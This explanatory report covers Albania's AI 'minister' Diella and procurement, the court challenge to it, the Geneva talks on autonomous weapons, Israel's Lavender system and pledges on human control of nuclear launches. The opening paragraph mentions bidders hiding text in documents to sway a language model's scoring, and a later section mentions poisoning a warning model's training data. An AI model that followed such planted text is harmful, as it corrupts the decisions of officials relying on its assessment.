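The result changes when the weight on price falls below 50%. An official who expects bids like these could sell the contract to B by choosing the weights, and the software would still apply them correctly to every bid. A firm could also bribe officials to set a requirement that only it meets, or to add a flattering entry to the database of past performance. AKSHI's staff could change the model's instructions or leak a rival's bid. A language model adds another weakness, because a bidder can hide text in its documents to influence the model's assessment.

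Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency in charge of Diella. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution unit announced the house arrest of AKSHI's director and her deputy over an alleged criminal group that rigged contract awards through intimidation. El País reports that the allegations include the kidnapping of a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender. The two officials had not been formally charged as of January 2026, according to Antena 3. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency was still under investigation in September. Pérez's account gives no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself.

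The allegations remain unproven, but the method they describe is a problem for Rama's argument. If a gang frightens a competitor out of bidding, an evaluator that nobody can bribe can rank the remaining bids accurately and still award the contract to the gang. Preventing this takes investigators with the power to question people and seize records. According to Antena 3, the European Union reported in November 2025 that the same prosecution unit had achieved positive results against high-level corruption, but that corruption remained widespread in vulnerable sectors.

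Software could make tenders somewhat less corrupt. If the government published the criteria before bidding opened and let outsiders rerun the scoring, an auditor could check every award, whereas no one can check a committee member's private preferences. There would also be fewer people to bribe and fewer to monitor, but each could do more damage, because a corrupt change to a shared template affects every tender that uses it. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that without integrity in the surrounding system, AI could become a black box that centralises power. Whether she is right depends largely on what the government discloses. In October 2025, DW reported that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

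### The Constitutional Court case

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the clauses on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reported.

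The case failed because the court found no basis for examining the clauses. It can review general rules in the abstract, but these clauses addressed only one named person, the prime minister. The court can also settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members had not identified any power of their own that the president had taken. It could not review whether Diella was eligible for office because the decrees had not appointed Diella to any office. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the virtual minister is an AI program with no legal capacity and no rights of its own. It is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, property or separate liability.

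On the Constitutional Court's reasoning, there was no appointment to uphold, although the headline of Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) could suggest that the court upheld one. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* likewise explains that the ruling did not confirm that the arrangement was constitutional. The government can therefore keep using the ministerial title, which opponents have found hard to challenge because it carries no legal power.

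Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They held that the court should have decided the substance of the case, and that an AI system cannot perform a minister's constitutional function because that requires a human who bears political and legal responsibility. They also thought the government could not excuse the title of minister as a matter of image, because the title conflicts with the law on how the cabinet and administration are organised. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning went further than necessary. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports his warning that the extra reasoning might prevent related claims later.

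The majority set out conditions for any use of AI in public administration. A technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and the official who legally holds the power is always responsible for what the tool does. Institutions need a clear legal framework, human oversight, protection against algorithmic bias, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. The court did not test Diella against these conditions, so their practical effect will depend on a later case. One could arise if Diella begins to rank bids and a losing firm sues, although the firm might first have to show that Diella's output was a legal decision.

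It is also unclear which statute would supply the framework. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law does not define how AI may operate in government or who is accountable for it. Albania has promised to align its law with the EU's, and DW reports that the EU AI Act classes systems like Diella as high-risk. But the Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention public procurement, so adopting it might leave those questions largely unanswered.

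### Whether a constitution could admit an AI minister

The government used the avatar's speech to parliament to make its constitutional argument. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". This argument is weak under the present text. Anyone eligible for parliament can become a minister, but only adult citizens are eligible, and software has no age of majority or nationality.

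A country could amend such a rule. The law already gives rights and duties to companies, and a legislature could do the same for an AI system. But a company has assets to pay damages and acts through people a court can punish. An AI minister would need substitutes for both, perhaps a compensation fund and a named official who answers for its conduct, though that official would then be doing much of what a constitution expects of a minister.

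The oath and the duty to answer to parliament raise a similar difficulty. A program can recite an oath, but an oath matters because the person who takes it can lose office, reputation or liberty by breaking it. If parliament questions the avatar, the answers will depend on AKSHI's scripts and on a model that a foreign company trained, and members who dislike the answers will have to press Rama instead.

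Human ministers can also be difficult to hold to account, but they can be suspended and potentially put on trial. In late 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders. El País reports that the Constitutional Court barred her from exercising her functions in February 2026, while Rama opposed having parliament lift her immunity. In Diella's case, the opposition has asked whether police would arrest the programmer if the system enabled a fraud.

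### An advisory seat in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a formal place in government without calling it a minister. The country has had a human minister for artificial intelligence, Omar Al Olama, since 2017. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Advisory members do not vote, so the human members keep the formal power to decide.

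The cabinet had already approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. The office is to use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of legislation and propose amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The announcements don't show how much of any law the AI has drafted or how often ministers follow its advice.

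Named people adopt every law under this design, so no AI has to take an oath or stand as a defendant. The design may still give the AI more influence than Diella has ever had, because the AI can shape the options that ministers see and a shorter timetable gives them less time to look for others. Outside checks are also weaker than in Albania, where the opposition could bring its challenge to a constitutional court. The Emirati federal assembly is largely advisory and cannot dismiss the cabinet.

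## Autonomous weapons and the Geneva negotiations

The EU's AI Act leaves the regulation of lethal force to public international law. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether that law needs new rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026, they agreed for the first time on the main elements of such rules. In November, they gave themselves two more years to turn those elements into an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

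### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, as would a protocol on autonomous weapons.

The parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop a proposal that all the others support. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the parties still agreed under this rule to ban blinding lasers in 1995. On landmines, governments tired of waiting left the process and wrote the Ottawa Convention of 1997 themselves. The United States never ratified it, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, which suggests that a treaty can influence states outside it. But a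 ban among willing states can weaken when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Ottawa Convention because they feared Russia.

The early talks on autonomous weapons were informal. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

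### The law that already applies

Humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, but its duty to verify targets is hard to apply when a machine chooses them. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, a legal analysis of the Geneva drafts, notes that military manuals apply this duty to the specific person or object under attack. Norway's manual, for example, requires a planned attack to locate "the right person". An operator who chooses the target can finish checking it before launch, but when the weapon chooses, nobody knows beforehand which object to check. The attacker must either rely on the weapon's sensors for part of the checking or confine the weapon to a place where everything that fits its target profile is a lawful target.

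Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 protocol with the targeting rules, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it has reviewed its new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

Article 36 reviews are a limited check. Each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the results, so other states cannot tell how thorough a review was. A weapon that relies on machine learning may behave differently after its maker retrains it, or after an army moves it from a desert to a city. Reviewers can limit their approval to stated conditions and repeat the review after each significant update, but the article does not set how often they must repeat it. Lawyers disagree about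 whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets, since such software is not obviously a weapon.

### Unpredictable weapons

One argument for new rules is that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use lawfully. A commander must be able to anticipate roughly what an attack will do in order to judge whether it is proportionate, and the law forbids attacks whose effects he cannot limit. But A News points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Software trained on examples may also react to an unfamiliar scene in a way that no test revealed.

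A commander who releases a weapon for ten minutes over open sea, against one type of warship, can foresee nearly every possible result, but one who releases it for a week over a city can foresee very few. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (2020) uses a standard of reasonable foreseeability, since war has always involved uncertainty and mechanical failures. This is a good reply to the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it does not help a commander who releases a weapon over a city for a week, because he has little basis for predicting what it will do.

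Some supporters of autonomous weapons claim that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that a robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it is clear whether an approaching person is armed, and that it will not retaliate for a comrade's death. He cites a US Army mental-health survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect.

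The survey is evidence of how badly soldiers can behave, but it does not show that machines would do better. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told WGCU that autonomous weapons cannot read contextual signals as a human can. She worries that they will attack soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded or trying to surrender. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) raises the same concern about fighters who mingle with civilians.

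These are partly technical problems, and better systems may reduce them. A fair test would compare a particular weapon with trained soldiers doing the same task under realistic conditions, but militaries have published little evidence of this kind. Arkin's argument also depends on commanders wanting to obey the law. Some soldiers refuse unlawful orders, but a weapon will carry them out unless someone has designed it not to.

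### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap". The argument has four steps:

1. When an attack unlawfully kills civilians, somebody should answer for it, both to recognise the victims' suffering and to deter others.
2. Criminal law generally punishes people only for harm that they intended or knowingly risked.
3. If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people, its commander and programmers may have done neither, and a court cannot punish a machine.
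4. Armies that use such weapons will therefore commit some unlawful killings for which nobody answers.

E-International Relations disputes the third step. It argues that people are responsible for the effects they intend and for unintended effects they could have foreseen, so responsibility never passes to the weapon. A commander who releases a weapon he knows is unreliable has knowingly taken a risk. His state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces, whether or not any individual has committed a crime.

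This reply closes only part of the gap. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness may not be enough for a conviction there. Even where it is enough, a prosecutor must prove what the commander knew about the weapon's failures. States could make reckless deployment a crime, and they could make such cases easier to prove by requiring weapons to keep detailed logs.

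Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, thinks legal responsibility is not enough. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), it told the expert group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. One reason to agree is that convicting a commander for what a weapon did, when he could neither understand nor stop it, would make him a scapegoat.

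### Whether a machine may kill a person

Some critics would object to machines killing people even if the machines were accurate and the law named someone responsible. They argue that killing is justified only if someone has recognised the target as a human being and judged the killing necessary. A machine can only match sensor readings to a profile, they say, so it treats the person as an object, even if he is a lawful target and nobody else is hurt. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, made a similar argument in November 2026. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes him as saying machines "cannot understand the value of human life".

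The main objection to the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people without considering them as individuals, as when an artillery crew shells a trench. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them on dignity grounds would lead to more civilian deaths.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the artillery crew at least decided to shell that trench at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill someone hours after the last human decision. Anti-personnel mines can also kill long after anyone decides to use them, and most states have banned them. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact" closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine. But governments banned mines largely because they keep maiming civilians long after a war ends, so the precedent gives the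 dignity argument only limited support.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The dignity argument applies only to weapons that target people, and the unpredictability argument applies only to weapons whose effects their users cannot foresee. Most supporters of a treaty therefore propose prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for states to conclude such a treaty by 2026. He wanted it to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law.

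Campaigners want broader prohibitions. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed banning weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people. All other autonomous weapons would have to remain under meaningful human control.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service, a change that a weapon designed to recognise buses cannot detect.

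These proposals depend on what counts as meaningful human control, a phrase that spread after the British campaign group Article 36 proposed it in 2013. Such control usually calls for limits on a weapon's targets, area of operation and running time. For a very fast weapon, these limits matter more than the ability to stop it, because nobody could react in time.

The United States rejects the term "human control". In May 2025 it argued that the term is new and that humanitarian law does not require such control (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). This is a reasonable reading of the existing treaties, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions, without specifying how closely they must control a weapon. But it does not show that the existing law is adequate, which supporters of a treaty dispute.

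### The elements adopted in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. Delegates officially stopped the clock that evening and carried on, so some accounts give the date as 5 September. The following week the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements at a preparatory meeting, which a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. They cover:

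- a characterisation, or working definition, of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
- the application of humanitarian law to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and how people are to exercise both;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances;
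- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The July draft was stronger than the final text. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a requirement the ICRC urged states to keep. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, but no longer mentions those four qualities. The final text also omits the draft's references to ethics and to design and development. Human Rights Watch says certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on the changes.

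The remaining requirements add little to existing law, which already prohibits using a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The dropped requirements would have added more, including a traceable record of how a weapon chose its target. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a commander or the software was at fault.

Some disputes were about single words. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that he had removed one paragraph because some of them considered "shall" to be treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion, noting that the paragraph had covered manufacturing, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

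The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

Turkey joined the consensus but interpreted the text narrowly. Its delegate said that "must" refers only to obligations each state already has, and that "control and human judgment" sets no new standard and does not require constant direct control. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. Austria wanted to start treaty negotiations from the same text.

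### Which weapons the definition covers

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said on the last day of the September talks that the group understood its revised definition to depend on a weapon's capabilities, regardless of its designed purpose. Under this reading, a weapon is not autonomous if it is limited to a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular formation they have identified, but it is autonomous if people specify only a class, such as tanks, and the system finds the individual targets itself.

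Some ships carry a Phalanx gun, which can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire automatically. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) lists it with the Patriot and Iron Dome air defence systems as relatively uncontroversial, because they operate within strict parameters and target ordnance. Phalanx still appears to meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, since its crew does not choose each target and its defensive purpose does not matter. The word "lethal" leaves some doubt, because destroying a missile kills nobody, but Phalanx can also hit a crewed aircraft.

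Meeting the definition would not make Phalanx illegal. When it is used against missiles, its targets are military by nature, it fires for seconds at a time, and its crew can turn it off, so even the ICRC's stricter rules would probably allow this use. Such systems can still make fatal errors. In 2003 a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

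A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it has a target, then dives into the target and explodes. With many models, an operator picks the target on a screen, but Israel's Harpy searches by itself for radars whose signals match those in its memory. Its crew chooses only the area and the kind of target, so Harpy meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. It would also satisfy the ICRC's restriction to military objects. But Harpy cannot judge whether destroying a radar beside a hospital would be proportionate, so its crew must consider this before launch.

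A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, is harder to classify. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation, which found that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. Russia could argue that people chose the station and the software chose only where to hit it. But if the software could find propane tanks elsewhere without help, the drone would probably count as autonomous under in den Bosch's reading, whatever it did that day. Outsiders would need to examine the software to learn whether it could, and a government at war has little reason to let them.

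### Lavender and the limits of the definition

Israel's reported Lavender system would probably fall outside the definition, even though it may have greatly influenced who was killed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to armed groups and marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

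If the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. Spending 20 seconds on each person would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. The reports do not establish how many people the army attacked because they were on the list.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own restrictions. Even if this rule existed, the officers' account could be accurate, because it concerns what the reviewers did in practice. Without the software's records and the review logs, outsiders cannot determine how carefully the reviewers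 checked each person.

On either account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot attack anyone. People approved the targets, and other people carried out the strikes. The Geneva elements on human control would not apply to it, although the ordinary duties to verify targets and avoid disproportionate harm would. GCSP (2024), a Geneva security policy centre, warned the expert group that autonomous weapons could be under only "nominal human control", in which automation bias leads people to defer to a machine. The same problem arises when someone has 20 seconds to reject a recommendation. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack their own targets could encourage armies to stay outside it by keeping a person who approves everything.

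### What governments want

Few governments openly oppose all human control, but they disagree about whether the law should define it. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate described human control as important for complying with humanitarian law but said each state should decide what form it takes. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war. The United States has also moved away from binding rules, proposing to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Campaigners also name India and Israel among the opponents of negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

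China's delegate welcomed the September report and supported further rules under the convention, but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not their development. The ban might affect very little, because China's definition covers only weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want.

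Austria has been one of the most insistent supporters of a treaty. Its delegate warned in September that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing, and asked for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

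Support looked wider still in the UN General Assembly, where countries vote by majority. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 votes for a similar resolution the year before. The resolutions are not binding, and a vote to negotiate "an instrument" is not necessarily a vote for a binding treaty. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty at the November conference.

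### The November conference and its mandate

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia drew out the talks and that the United States also opposed binding rules.

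Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties agreed on "develop". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told reporters about the change, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

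Under the mandate, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although its schedule runs past Guterres's deadline of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots warned that the delay put civilians at risk.

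The mandate is some progress, because the group's previous task was only to formulate elements. But the governments that kept "negotiate" out of the mandate will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028, and they can slow the work before then. Procedural disputes had already prevented the November conference from reviewing the convention's existing protocols.

Supporters could take the negotiations elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. The precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013. This route would produce a treaty on autonomous weapons sooner, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join. The choice depends partly on whether a strict treaty without those countries would restrain them more than a weak one they helped to write.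 The landmine ban gives some hope for a strict treaty, but autonomous weapons may be harder for a major army to give up because they may be much more useful than mines were.

### Commitments without binding force

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI more broadly than the Geneva talks, including software that recommends targets. The Netherlands and South Korea began the series in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

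The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. Endorsing countries agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and train staff to recognise automation bias. They should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

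These commitments would address several of the problems that the officers described in Lavender if armies followed them. But nobody checks whether armies do, and a government can abandon its commitments without breaking international law. The first version of the US declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

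## Keeping humans in nuclear launch decisions

The United States objects to the term "human control" in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons but has used it in promises about nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, have said that people will stay in control of these weapons. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. None of these statements is a treaty obligation. Some cover only the decision to launch, and others also cover the information that leads to it.

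### From warning to launch

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take less than 15. A government that fears losing its own missiles on the ground may want to fire them before the attack arrives. It would have to complete four steps in that time:

1. Warning: satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight.
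2. Assessment: officers judge whether the signals show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading.
3. Decision: a political leader chooses whether and how to respond. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and advisers offer him a set of prepared options.
4. Launch: commanders send the order with codes that prove it is genuine, and crews fire the weapons.

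Militaries call the equipment and procedures behind these steps nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

AI could be used at every step of a nuclear launch decision. During detection, a model trained on sensor data might tell a missile launch from a forest fire or glare. During assessment, software could merge satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one picture. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warning that such a picture "may create false confidence" in the information that leaders rely on. At the decision step, algorithms could draw up counterstrike options suited to the attack in progress. At the last step, AI could route the order around damaged communication links or, in the extreme case, issue the order itself.

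Militaries disclose little about how far this has gone. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. He was describing analysis, which makes up most of the first two steps.

Nuclear warning is also a hard problem for machine learning. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that developers have little data for training or testing a warning model, so one that does well in simulations may fail in operation. An enemy could tamper with the training data to make the model ignore certain threats, and people might not notice until a crisis.

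### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that an attack comes on 1 day in 100,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it will correctly report about one attack and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1%:

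(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

An officer who has heard that the detector is "99% accurate" may conclude, when the alarm sounds, that an attack is almost certain. If she approves a launch every time it sounds, she adds almost no protection, because a fully automatic system would have launched in response to the same alarms.

A person reviewing an alarm adds much more if she can consult a second source. If a second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in a million days without an attack, and about 91% of their joint alarms will be real. But the detectors may share a flaw, perhaps because the same software interprets both. If the second repeats even a tenth of the first one's false alarms, only about 9% of the joint alarms will be real. Merging all the data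 in one AI system could therefore remove the independence that makes a second source valuable.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real frequency of attacks, since no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack. The frequency also changes with politics. If a crisis raises the estimated chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, a single alarm from the same detector has a 91% chance of being real. A person who understands the political situation can take this into account, although a frightened leader may overestimate the danger.

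AI might also help by reducing false alarms. If a better model cut their rate a hundredfold, about half of all alarms in the original example would be real. That would be a great improvement, but launching in response to a single alarm would still be a mistake about half the time. Officers might also trust the better system more than its accuracy justified.

### Petrov and Perimeter

The Soviet Union had a false alarm of this kind on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer showed that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing.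 The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov could not have ordered a launch. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on. A government could replace him with software and still keep a promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as long as a leader made the final choice. No one can know what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because his superiors might also have waited for the radars.

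Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, entered service in 1985. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand, after the idea of a machine that retaliates when everyone in charge has died. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but built one that kept people in the launch decision. Leaders could activate Perimeter during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

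Perimeter would satisfy a rule that requires only that a human make the final decision. But the officers would be relatively junior, with no one left to consult, and they would depend on the system for information about what had happened outside. Still, Perimeter could have made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who trusted it to ensure retaliation even if he died could wait out a doubtful warning. It also reacted to explosions, which are less ambiguous than a bright spot on a satellite image.

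### What each state has promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the commitments. The Russian wording below is an unofficial machine translation.

| Source | Key words | Covers the launch decision? | Covers the information behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
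| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Its execution | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | humans take "the ultimate responsibility" | By implication | Unclear |
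| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | By implication | Unclear |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 paper much broader than the Biden–Xi statement. In it, the three Western powers promised to keep people involved in producing the warnings and assessments that reach a leader, which would include work like Petrov's. They did not define which actions are "critical", so a government could decide that sorting satellite signals is routine and automate it.

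The May 2026 report shows that the Trump administration has kept the US policy, with some changes in wording. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The new report replaces that phrase with "in all cases". The new wording could be stricter, because it has no exception for actions that are not critical, or looser, because one person somewhere in a long process of analysis might be enough to satisfy it.

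Section 1638 is the only one of these commitments that a legislature enacted, but it is a statement of policy. It protects the principle that, after the president has decided, people must act to carry out the order. That principle would stop software from firing the missiles by itself, but not from leading the president to believe that an attack had begun. The defence bill for 2027 also has a clause on AI and nuclear weapons.

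Russia's report describes its existing practice, including "strict oversight" by the country's top leaders, but does not specify which tasks people must perform. The omission seems deliberate. In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that human control was an important limit on weapons with AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. If Russia objects to every available term for the degree of control, it will be hard to hold it to any particular degree.

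India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, a phrase that might cover decisions about warning and alert levels. In October an Indian delegate told a UN committee only that humans should make the decision to use the weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. It also endorsed the 2024 Seoul blueprint on military AI, which repeats the broader Western wording.

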